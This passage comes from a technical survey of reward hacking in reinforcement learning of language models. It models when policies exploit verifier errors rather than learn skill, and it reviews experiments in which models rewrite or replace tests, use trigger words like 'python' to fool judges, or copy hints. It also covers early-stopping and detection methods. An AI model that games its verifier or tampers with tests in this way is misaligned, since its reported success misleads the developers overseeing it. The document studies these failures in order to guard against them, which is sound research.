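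$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x}{1-x} = e - s$$

Time is in arbitrary units, because the number of training steps per unit depends on the learning rate. If 1 in 10,000 responses uses the exploit at first, the logarithm starts at −9.2, and the two shares are equal when it reaches zero. If the exploit always works ($e = 1$) and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, the logarithm takes 9.2/0.7, or about 13 units, to reach zero. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, it takes 9.2/0.1, or about 92 units.

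| Initial share of the exploit | Time until equal, $s = 0.3$ | Time until equal, $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 92 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 138 |

The exploit grows from the first update, but it takes half of the 13-unit run to reach 1% of responses. The run would therefore look like a long honest period followed by a fast takeover. Nothing in the equation favours skill, so late exploitation may only mean that the exploit was rare at first.

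If $s$ stays constant, true reward, $s(1-x)$, can only fall as $x$ rises. A run therefore counts as skill first only if honest attempts improve during the delay.

GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is about $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ while the exploit is rare. For $e = 1$, the growth rate becomes $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, or 1.53 at $s = 0.3$ and 0.33 at $s = 0.9$. More honest success still slows the exploit, but over this range it does so by a factor of 4.6, compared with 7 without the division.

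### Longer delays under plain policy gradient

The model assumes that a rare exploit grows by the same percentage per unit of time as a common one. Plain policy gradient doesn't work this way. In the standard softmax set-up, the policy keeps a score for each strategy and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for a score is the strategy's probability times its advantage, a formula that appears in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). A strategy that the policy rarely samples therefore gets only a weak push, even if it earns a lot. For two strategies, the equation becomes

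$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x}{1-x} = 2x(1-x)(e-s)$$

For a small initial share $x_0$, the time until the shares are equal is roughly $1/(2x_0(e-s))$. This delay is roughly proportional to $1/x_0$, whereas in the first model it grows with the logarithm of $1/x_0$. Reducing the initial share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 makes the delay about 93 times as long, compared with twice as long in the first model.

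*Rate or Fate?* covers both forms. Under plain GRPO, the growth rate also depends on the share, but it becomes constant again if each update includes a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. A real language model probably falls in between, because common optimizers enlarge weak gradients and an exploit shares much of its wording with ordinary responses.

Rarity delays exploitation in both models, but plotting the exploit's share on a logarithmic scale might show which is closer. The share would rise in a straight line under the first model, while under plain policy gradient it would stay almost flat for most of the run and then rise sharply.

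### When honest attempts improve in time

If honest attempts improve during training, the exploit loses its advantage while it is still spreading. Suppose $s$ starts at 0.3 and the failure rate $1-s$ halves every $H$ units. With $e = 1$, the logarithm can rise by at most $0.7H/\ln 2$, or about $1.01H$, over all of training. It needs to rise by 9.2, so the exploit never takes over if $H$ is less than about 9.

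The exploit starts at 1 in 10,000 responses in each of these examples:

| Honest failures | Exploit's success rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 70% | 1 | Equal shares at 13 units |
| Halve every 14 units | 1 | Equal shares at 21 units, when honest attempts succeed 76% of the time |
| Halve every 7 units | 1 | Exploit levels off at about 10% of responses |
| Halve every 14 units | 0.8 | Exploit peaks at about 1.5% of responses, then declines |

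In the second row, true reward climbs from 0.30 to about 0.58 at 13 units, when only 8% of responses use the exploit, and then drops.

If honest success levels off below $e$, the exploit always takes over eventually. The exploit declines only once honest attempts earn more reward than it does. This probably happened when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work half of the time. Wu and Tang's experiments also fit this pattern, since capping the honest reward made exploitation start earlier.

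In these examples, $s$ rises on a fixed schedule. In a real run, $s$ rises only through practice at honest attempts, so an exploit that spreads early also stops $s$ from rising.

### Correct answers and exploits in shared weights

A network stores honest methods and exploits in the same weights, so reinforcing one can strengthen or weaken the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive an equation that includes this effect. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer, and they follow $z$, the log of the ratio of exploits to right answers (not to all honest attempts):

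$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[(g_E - g_C)\cdot(g_C - g_N) + q\,\|g_E - g_C\|^2\right]$$

Here $p$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and $q$ is the share of accepted responses that are exploits. The vectors $g_C$, $g_E$ and $g_N$ are the directions in weight space that make correct answers, exploits and rejected responses more likely.

The first term in the brackets measures how much more exploits benefit than right answers do when the policy learns to give right answers instead of rejected ones. When this term is negative, it holds the exploit back. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, because exploits contribute more to each update as they become more common. When exploits are rare, the first term dominates. This may be why policies in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* were slower to exploit habits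 that mostly appeared in poor responses.

In a simple choice problem without text, Moya and colleagues found that the order depended on how common exploits were initially. When exploits made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, true reward rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% responses that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

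Right answers and exploits should have started out about equally common, and they earned the same reward. If policies generally preferred skill, that preference should have shown up here. But copying a hint is much easier than applying the rules, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for skill when solving and exploiting are equally hard.

### Random errors and the sign of J

A simpler rule decides the direction of learning when errors are random. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad and colleagues, uses

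$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and FPR is the false-positive rate among wrong ones. Under GRPO, a right answer's average advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers therefore become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative, and at zero the policy has no direction to learn in.

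Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps while flipping verdicts at random. Accuracy started at 12.8%.

| $J$ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3, only false negatives | 16.0% |
| 0.3, only false positives | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results support the rule about direction. They give weaker support to the claim that noise changes only the speed of learning, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended.

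The rule doesn't determine whether solving or exploiting comes first when a policy can trigger the verifier's errors. The "python" verifier accepted every right answer, so its TPR was 1 and $J$ could never be negative. Under the rule, accuracy should not have fallen, but Qwen's dropped below 1%.

The rule fails here because it assumes every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. With a trigger, a wrong answer passes exactly when it contains the trigger. If 1% of wrong answers contain it, $J$ starts at 0.99, which looks like an excellent verifier. The policy can still raise its reward by switching from honest attempts, which sometimes fail, to wrong answers that contain the trigger.

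This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The rate still affects how much a given kind of error hurts the policy, and random errors can lower final accuracy when training time is limited or a KL penalty is used. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

Gupta and Joshi also suggest that the damage from a trigger follows the product of its conditional advantage and its initial frequency. The trigger phrases in the arithmetic experiments don't quite fit this pattern. "Reason step by" had a product of −0.017 and a final true reward of 0.02, "let me verify" had −0.008 and 0.89, and "to the result" had +0.033 and 0.68. The phrase with the middle product did the least harm, so the outcomes can't be ranked by the product alone.

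### What the two-strategy model leaves out

**Transfer between prompts.** The model has one exploit share for all prompts, so an exploit the policy learns on one prompt is available on every other. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiments don't transfer this way, because each worked on only one exercise.

Even exploits of the same loophole differ in how well they spread. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to rank coding problems by how much a rewarded exploit on one problem encourages exploits on others. The exploits on the top three problems were hard-coded answers or crude shortcuts, such as a program that returned a memorized result for one grid size and zero for most others. When exploitation began also depended on the order of the problems, which is not a factor in the model.

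The equations treat the exploit's share as a smooth quantity, but a real policy samples a rare exploit only occasionally. If an exploit appears in 1 in 10,000 responses and each step samples 256 responses, about 8% of runs would not sample it at all in the first 100 steps, so chance alone can considerably change when exploitation begins.

**Regularization.** A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ pulls the policy towards its starting point. In the first model, the logarithm of the ratio then settles at its initial value plus $(e-s)/\beta$. An exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 with $e - s = 0.7$ can take over only if $\beta$ is below about 0.076. A penalty can therefore keep a rare exploit rare permanently, but it restrains rare correct methods in the same way. Neither Zhang's experiments nor those in *Rate or Fate?* used a KL penalty.

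The model treats an exploit's success rate $e$ as constant, but Wu and Tang's policies first rewrote their tests in a way that failed and later found a version that worked. Honest attempts and exploits can also be hard to tell apart. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, the policy moved from solutions that passed every test to honest-looking ones that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. Sustained exploitation began around step 164, about 60 steps after the policy's answers to direct questions had shown reasoning about exploits.

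The model also assumes that an exploit replaces solving. But a policy can write "Certainly" and still solve the problem, which is why that trigger caused a plateau instead of a collapse.

### The cases compared

Many of the initial frequencies in this table are rough estimates.

| Case | Kind of error | Initial frequency | Supply of honest reward | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rate or Fate?*, positive $J$ | Random | Set by the experimenters | 13% of programs right at first | Skill only, but slower |
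| Yang and colleagues, half of the keys wrong | Task-bound | Wrong answers the model already gave | Half of the keys correct | Skill first, then prompts with wrong keys lag |
| Gao and colleagues, reward model | Many, not known in advance | Unknown | Graded scores | Both together, then true reward falls |
| Egashira and colleagues, near misses | Between task-bound and trigger | Unknown | 16–21% of answers right at first | Both together, then a plateau |
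| Egashira and colleagues, "python" | Trigger | Low | 16–21% of answers right at first | Exploit first |
| Zhang, weak tests | Task-bound | 15% of passing programs | About half of programs right during training | Exploitation never grows |
| Wong and colleagues, replaceable tests | Altered verifier | About 0.1% | About 20% of problems solved at first | Skill first, then exploit |
| Wu and Tang, rewritable tests | Altered verifier | High, but early versions fail | Low | Exploit takes over with little skill gained |
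| Khalifa and colleagues, primed models | Altered verifier | Close to zero | Still rising | Exploit cuts learning short in two models |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned judge | Trigger | Probably very low | About 40% on benchmarks at first | Skill first, exploit near step 450 |
| Helff and colleagues, logic checker | General shortcut | Probably low | Scarce on harder problems | Skill first, exploit from about step 250 |
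| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Planted trigger | Depends on the habit | Graded scores | Exploit after 68–478 steps or never, with little skill gained |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Many lenient verdicts | 39–63% of the first new credits | Graded scores | Both together |
| He and colleagues, majority answers | Wrong majority answers | Answers the model already preferred | Depends on how often the majority is right | True reward rises, then falls |
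| Moya and colleagues, copied hints | General shortcut | About 30% | About 30% of answers right at first | Exploit first |

In the clearest skill-first cases, from Wong and Huang, the exploit was rare and honest attempts already earned a fair amount of reward. Where copied hints were as common as right answers, the policy turned to the exploit immediately. But a rare exploit doesn't guarantee that a model will learn much first, since two of the primed models switched to exploits while they were still improving.

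Comparing rows is risky because they also differ in model, task and learning rate, so experiments that changed one factor at a time are better evidence. Wu and Tang's caps provide such evidence on honest reward, and the planted mistakes in arithmetic provide it on the kind of error. The best evidence on initial frequency comes from the choice problem that Moya and colleagues studied, which is far simpler than training a language model. Initial frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues found cases where the policy that exploited more at first reached onset later.

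### How far the supervised analogy goes

The comparison with wrong labels works best for verifier errors that a policy can't learn to exploit repeatedly, such as random errors and isolated wrong answer keys. The gradient cancellation that protects image classifiers early in training also helps with these errors.

When the exploit relies on a trigger, it is itself a shared pattern. The principle that networks first learn whatever is easy and common still holds, but it is no longer a reason to expect skill first, because it also predicts that the policy will learn the exploit quickly after sampling it often enough.

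The two settings also differ in why models learn the errors second. Image classifiers learn randomly wrong labels late even when these make up 40% of the training set. In RL, the exploit tends to come late when the policy rarely produces it, and making it more common can reverse the order, as it did in the choice problem. Late exploitation in RL is therefore weak evidence that the task was easier to learn than the exploit.

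Even after a classifier begins to memorize wrong labels, it still sees all the correct ones in every pass through the data, but a policy that has switched to an exploit rarely tries to solve the task and so has little left to learn from.

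## Whether early stopping or checkpoint selection can use the order

Stopping training before an image classifier begins to memorize noisy labels preserves most of its accuracy. The same approach seems possible for a policy that learns to solve its task before it learns to exploit the verifier. A developer could end the run early, or let it finish and keep an earlier saved version of the policy, which is called checkpoint selection. Ending the run early saves computation, but the policy's quality depends only on which version the developer keeps.

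### When an earlier checkpoint is better

An earlier checkpoint is worth keeping only if true reward peaks before the end of the run and the developer can find that peak without relying on the training verifier. Any skill the policy would have learned later must also be worth less than the exploitation avoided.

The table shows how much choosing the best checkpoint could have recovered in some of the runs from earlier sections. The last column gives the result of similar training with a verifier that the policy exploited less or not at all.

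| Weakness of the verifier | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint | Less exploited verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths judge accepts single symbols | Collapsed | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Lenient rubric judge (HealthBench score) | A quarter of the gain lost | 0.293 | 0.316 |
| Weak tests for software repairs | 55.5% or less | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Accepts sums within 10% of the true value (Qwen) | 69.2% | About the same | 85.6% |
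| Accepts any response with "python" (Qwen) | 0.6% | About 21%, near the start | 85.6% |
| Weak MBPP tests (Qwen) | No clear fall | About the same | 0.2 points higher |

Checkpoint selection works best when the policy collapses late in training. With the maths judge, the best checkpoint was almost as good as a policy that never exploited its verifier. The "python" run also collapsed, but the policy had learned so little by then that the best checkpoint was roughly the untrained model. When a run plateaus, no earlier checkpoint is better, and the same is true when the share of false positives stays constant, as in Zhang's MBPP runs. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and it can't recover the missing skill either.

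True reward may not capture everything a developer cares about. An exploit can be worse than an ordinary wrong answer, for example because it hides the failure. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 60% of problems and exploits the verifier on 10%, while a later one solves 65% and exploits it on 35%. The early checkpoint is better if the extra harm from an exploit, compared with an ordinary wrong answer, is more than a fifth of the value of a correct answer.

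The start of exploitation is also a poor guide to when true reward peaks. In arithmetic, the policy exploited the near-miss verifier almost from the beginning, while it was still getting better at sums. Stopping at the first sign of exploitation would have prevented that improvement. Stopping then may sacrifice little in other cases, since Deng and colleagues' curricula almost doubled the time before exploitation began but barely raised clean accuracy.

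### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) derives an early-stopping rule that can prevent true reward from falling without measuring it, given a limit on how much the verifier and the true reward can disagree.

Their argument is geometric. Each policy takes each action in each situation with some frequency, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A policy reaches a face when it stops using some action altogether, because a frequency can't fall below zero.

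Average reward is a linear function on this space, so each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions for verifier reward and true reward. Training first moves the policy straight along the verifier's direction, which also raises true reward if $\theta$ is below 90°. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower true reward.

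The rule is to stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in verifier reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|$$

where $\|R_1\|$ is the fastest possible gain per unit of distance. If a step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the verifier's direction, its gain per unit of distance is $\cos(\varphi)\,\|R_1\|$. In the worst case, the true reward's direction lies $\theta$ further away on the other side, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the step. The step then lowers true reward if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$.

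Suppose the space has two dimensions and the verifier's direction points 20° above the horizontal. Training moves the policy in that direction until it meets a vertical wall and can only go straight up. This step is 70° from the verifier's direction, so verifier reward now rises at cos 70° = 0.34 of its fastest rate. If the developer knows only that $\theta$ is at most 30°, the threshold is sin 30° = 0.5. Training stops at the wall because 0.34 is below the threshold.

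The true reward's direction could be anywhere from 10° below the horizontal to 50° above it. Going up the wall lowers true reward only if that direction is below the horizontal, which is a sixth of the range. The stopping rule protects against the worst case, but it gives up some true reward in the other five sixths.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as moving through a grid, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but the policy lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The losses were smaller when $\theta$ was small.

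The guarantee holds only if the limit for $\theta$ is correct. If the true angle exceeds this limit, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. To achieve the best worst-case result, the rule also needs verifier reward to rise more and more slowly per unit of distance. If it doesn't, the rule may stop at a worse point than necessary, but true reward still won't have fallen.

The rule is hard to use with language models because the space is enormous and because $\theta$ ignores how likely the policy is to write each response. If a prompt has 100 possible answers and the verifier accepts the right one and one wrong one, $\theta$ is about 45°. With three wrong answers it is about 60°, so the rule stops training once verifier reward rises at less than 87% of its fastest rate. A trigger such as "python" probably makes the verifier accept far more wrong responses than there are right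 ones, so $\theta$ would be close to 90° and training would stop almost immediately. Stopping then would have been right for "python". But $\theta$ is just as large for "Certainly", and Qwen still got much better at arithmetic with that trigger, so the angle can't distinguish the two cases.

### Stopping after a measured decline

Most practical rules measure quality during training with a second scorer. *Rubric Dropout*, for example, tests the policy every 20 steps on prompts unlike those in training. Both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade each response. The paper also tracks how many grading criteria the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects.

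*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training after two consecutive declines in the evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper tests this rule in a simulator of a shared computing cluster, where 60% of the runs that used a reward model peaked and then declined, and the other 40% kept improving.

| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped | Stopped runs that were declining |
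|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Always stop at 65% of the run | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |

Training loss was a poor signal because it levelled off at about the same time in declining and healthy runs. The rule based on two declines got worse as the evaluations got noisier. At the highest noise level, it caught 69.6% of the declining runs and stopped 14.0% of the healthy ones.

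The scheduler saved more computation when it evaluated the policy more often. By default it evaluated it after every 15% of a run, so a run that peaked at 60% would stop at 90%. This saved about 10% of the planned computation overall. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24%, and evaluating every 30% reduced it to less than 1%.

The simulated curves make the task easier than it would be in practice. They contain no plateaus, and on a plateau the rule would often stop training by chance. If scores differ only by independent noise, three in a row decrease one time in six, and a series of ten contains such a run about 77% of the time. Stopping on a true plateau does little harm, but these chance stops mean a stop isn't good evidence of exploitation. The curves also contain no temporary dips. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work 80% of the time, Qwen's true reward fell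 before it recovered, so two early evaluations could have ended the run before the policy had learned anything.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) tested early stopping in real runs at Meta. Qwen2.5 models trained on competitive programming problems in ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps. With early stopping, each block started from the previous block's best checkpoint and ran for three more steps than the previous block had needed to reach its best score. The table shows the share of problems solved at the end of the last block. REINFORCE is an older and simpler training method than GRPO.

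| Model and method | Without early stopping | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, REINFORCE | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, REINFORCE | 11.8% | 22.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 20.7% | 17.0% |

Early stopping nearly doubled the larger model's average result with REINFORCE, although the intervals are wide and that average comes from only three runs. With GRPO, two of the three stopped runs beat the average without stopping, but the third collapsed in its last block. Keeping the best checkpoint from that block would presumably have avoided the drop.

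The collapses were abrupt and typically began around step 17 of a block, so a check at step 20 came too late. But they were easier to detect than most exploitation, because the score used for training collapsed. When a policy exploits its verifier, the verifier reward usually stays high and the decline shows only in a separate evaluation.

### Choosing among noisy scores

Scores from a separate evaluation are noisy, so the highest checkpoint score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 1 point. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high.

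Real evaluations are often noisier than that. If a policy answers about half of 500 test items correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/500}$, or about 2.2 percentage points. The table shows how far the best score exceeds the true score on average if all checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent.

| Checkpoints compared | Standard error of 1 point | 500 test items |
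|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |

The errors are usually not independent, because developers tend to test every checkpoint on the same items. If those items are easy, all the scores are too high, which doesn't affect the comparison. If the correlation between the errors is 0.75, the figures in the table fall by half.

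Choosing the highest-scoring of several equally good checkpoints doesn't hurt the policy, but the score overstates how good the policy is. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new items gives an unbiased score. Selection does more damage when the checkpoints differ by too little to detect reliably. If one is truly 2 points better than another, and each is tested on its own 500 items, the worse one will score higher about 26% of the time. A collapse from 49% to 12% is easy to detect with the same number of items.

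*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of RL for maths and code, reports that choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark gave scores 1.7 to 2.0 points higher on average than using the checkpoint at a fixed training budget. Some of the gap may reflect real changes in ability, since models get better and worse during training, but it could change which of two similar methods looks better. Most papers in the area don't state how they chose their checkpoints.

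The best checkpoint on one set of problems may not be the best on another. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO scored highest on its validation problems at step 145. On 256 evaluation tasks, that checkpoint succeeded 61.2% of the time, and the final checkpoint, at step 150, succeeded 61.9% of the time. The standard errors are about 1 point, so the difference is too small to show which checkpoint is better.

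Some developers choose checkpoints with the training verifier. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meanings, saves a checkpoint at every step and keeps the one with the highest training reward on held-out examples. This prevents hand-picking and avoids rewarding a policy for memorizing its training examples. But it doesn't protect against a general exploit, which also works on the held-out examples. A judge that accepts a single opening brace makes the same error on both sets, unlike the independent label errors in image classification. Selecting by the judge's score would therefore favour the policy that exploits the error most.

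### Signals that need no second verifier

A second verifier can be expensive or unavailable, so some researchers look for signs of exploitation in the reward model or the policy. Miao and colleagues train their reward model to represent each response internally as a compact list of numbers, discarding information that doesn't help predict human preferences. The numbers for responses that exploit the reward model tend to be far from those for the starting policy's responses.

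Miao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the starting policy's responses and measure how far each new response lies from its centre, adjusted for how much the original responses vary in each direction. They flag a response if one at least that far out would occur less than 1% of the time under the fitted distribution, which in two dimensions means about three standard deviations from the centre. The share of flagged responses should therefore start near 1%, and they propose stopping training when it rises.

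They observed the pattern with four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify exploits. But the method detects unusual responses, which may not be exploits, since a policy that learns a new way to solve problems may also move away from its starting point. The method would also probably miss an exploit that the starting policy already used often, like the wrong programs in Zhang's MBPP runs.

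Mahmoud and colleagues developed a signal for policies trained on rubrics, which they call the self-internalization gap. They give the policy a prompt together with its rubric, sample ten responses, and calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those responses with and without the rubric. The gap is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\right]$$

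where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). If a response has an average of −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reward from the panel of stronger judges, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak judge's own reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. The result also held for the larger policies, and response length didn't explain it.

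An error of 100 steps is tolerable if the decline is slow. On HealthBench, the policy lost a quarter of its gain over 250 steps, so stopping 100 steps late would lose about a tenth of the gain if the loss was steady. If the policy collapsed as in Lin's runs, stopping 100 steps late would be far too late. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two curves that both rise and then level off will be highly correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. The timing of the peak is a better test, but only two of the four runs, the ones with weak judges, had a clear peak partway through.

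The gap can't reveal problems with the rubric itself. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving through the last checkpoint in medicine, even though the same panel models preferred the untrained policy when they compared responses without a rubric.

### Limiting exposure to an unreliable reward

A developer can also decide in advance how long to train on an unreliable verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for a large reasoning model from the company DeepSeek. The second stage of RL took 1,700 steps. Rule-based programs scored the maths, coding and logic problems, and reward models scored more general requests. DeepSeek used the general requests and their preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it found that training with them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward models.

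For tasks without a reliable reward, the company relied mainly on examples prepared with human annotators and limited RL to hundreds of steps. The step limit takes advantage of the time a rare exploit needs to spread.

Over the final training stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The policy evidently didn't collapse, but the AlpacaEval judge is also a language model, so some of the AlpacaEval gain could come from preferences the judge shares with the reward models.

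The number 400 probably doesn't apply to other training set-ups, because the step at which exploitation takes over varies so much between experiments. A developer would need a test run to choose a sensible limit, and Deng and colleagues found large variation between identical runs, which suggests that one test run isn't enough.

### Whether a clean checkpoint is already disposed to exploit

A checkpoint that rarely exploits the verifier may still be close to doing so often. Beigi and colleagues looked for early signs of this in coding models trained against incomplete tests. Their measure, PRIME, combines how well a model can judge whether a program is correct, predict whether the tests will accept it, and explain how to exploit the difference between the two.

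They showed every checkpoint the same programs and asked a question about each ability. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of exploits in this fixed set for which the model scores at least 4 on all three questions. In the main run, the warning signs appeared in this order:

| Approximate step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judgments of correctness pass their threshold |
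| 47 | Predictions of what the tests accept pass theirs |
| 100 | True reward peaks |
| 103 | Explanations of exploits pass their threshold |
| 124 | PRIME score reaches 0.35 |
| 164 | At least a quarter of responses are exploits |

The PRIME score reached 0.35 about 40 steps before exploitation became widespread, but after true reward had peaked. It would therefore have been more useful for avoiding exploitation than for finding the best checkpoint. Beigi and colleagues chose 0.35 to describe these curves, although they report the same order for nearby values. Fixing the threshold before new runs would be a stricter test.

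The PRIME score also helped predict later exploitation in a way the current exploitation rate didn't. Among checkpoints where exploits made up less than 5% of responses, those with a high score averaged a 37% exploitation rate 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already had a rate of 15% to 30% but a low score averaged 25%.

Training on the correct reward didn't remove the model's disposition to exploit faulty tests. At step 180, when about 40% of responses were exploits, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps on the complete tests, they switched back to the faulty ones, and exploits again made up a quarter of responses within 22 steps. The first time, this took 164 steps. A model trained equally long on correct rewards that had never learned the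 exploit would be a fairer baseline than the untrained model, but the difference is large enough that the earlier exploitation probably mattered.

A high PRIME score need not be a problem, since a good programmer can also explain how to cheat a weak test. Whether the disposition matters depends on what the developer does next. If the policy is trained further on tasks with the same loophole, it will probably start exploiting it again quickly. If the developer deploys the policy instead, a low exploitation rate on the training tasks is limited evidence of how it will behave in use. Checkpoints with higher PRIME scores also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding.

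Selecting checkpoints by true reward alone can miss an exploit that the policy already uses. In the runs by Wong and colleagues, a correct solution that also replaced the tests counted as correct, so a checkpoint could have a high true reward and still tamper with the tests often. Developers should therefore check for the exploit as well as for wrong answers, at least when they know what it looks like.

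EleutherAI tried to use a model's reasoning to estimate the frequency of exploits that are still too rare to observe. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits and had it write reasoning that might precede them. They then had the original model continue from the opening words of this reasoning, and corrected the exploit rate for how unlikely the original model was to write those words itself. If an opening is 10,000 times less likely under the original model than under the copy, and 10% of the continuations are exploits, the estimate is 0.1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

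Early in training, these estimates were between two and five orders of magnitude too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The main reason seems to be that early exploits were accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, so starting the model on exploit-related reasoning did not reproduce the way most of them arose. Later, when 6.6% of responses were exploits, only 16.7% of those exploits lacked such words. PRIME and any other warning sign that depends on a model reasoning about exploits could have the same weakness.

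The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the 6 cases in which exploitation later exceeded 10% from the 10 in which it didn't. However, the researchers used supervised training on exploits instead of RL, and the cases mostly differed in whether the model had trained on exploits at all. Telling such cases apart is much easier than predicting which of several similar RL runs will lead to exploitation.

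### Repairing the verifier and resuming

Early stopping leaves the verifier's errors in place, so it can't improve the policy beyond the best point reached with that verifier. In the software-repair runs by Liu and colleagues, for example, no measured checkpoint trained on the original tests matched the best one trained on stronger tests. Correcting the verifier also helps with plateaus. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier on one step in ten, the plateaus mostly became delays.

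The best checkpoint is still a useful place to resume training. After a collapse like the one with "python", the last checkpoint produces almost nothing that the repaired verifier would reward. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, the policy still solved some problems when they switched to the complete tests, and the share of robustly correct solutions recovered to about 49%. Rolling back would have saved at least some of the training steps spent recovering, and might also have left the policy less prone to exploiting the verifier.

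Later checkpoints can help a developer repair the verifier because they show which of its errors the policy learned to exploit, including ones that an audit of the untrained model could miss. The developer could look for common patterns in the rewarded responses from these checkpoints, fix the errors, and restart training from the peak checkpoint.

Blocking only some of the exploits may achieve little. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three known exploits at step 180, the policy switched to the remaining one. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of responses used that exploit, depending on which one they had left open.

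Counting the errors that a repair removes is also misleading. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate was the same in every condition. The conditions differed in how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

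Before training, false positives made up about 13% of the responses that earned reward. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, this share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. The results differ because the problems share weights. If a wrong answer earns reward on only one problem, its rejection on the other 63 also makes the model less likely to give it on that one. If it earns reward on all 64, training on every problem makes the model more likely to give it. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect.

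Two repairs that removed the same number of errors produced true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues therefore recommend first fixing the wrong answers the model already gives on many problems. Their recommendation fits the finding that Zhang's task-bound errors never spread, while the triggers in arithmetic took over whole runs.

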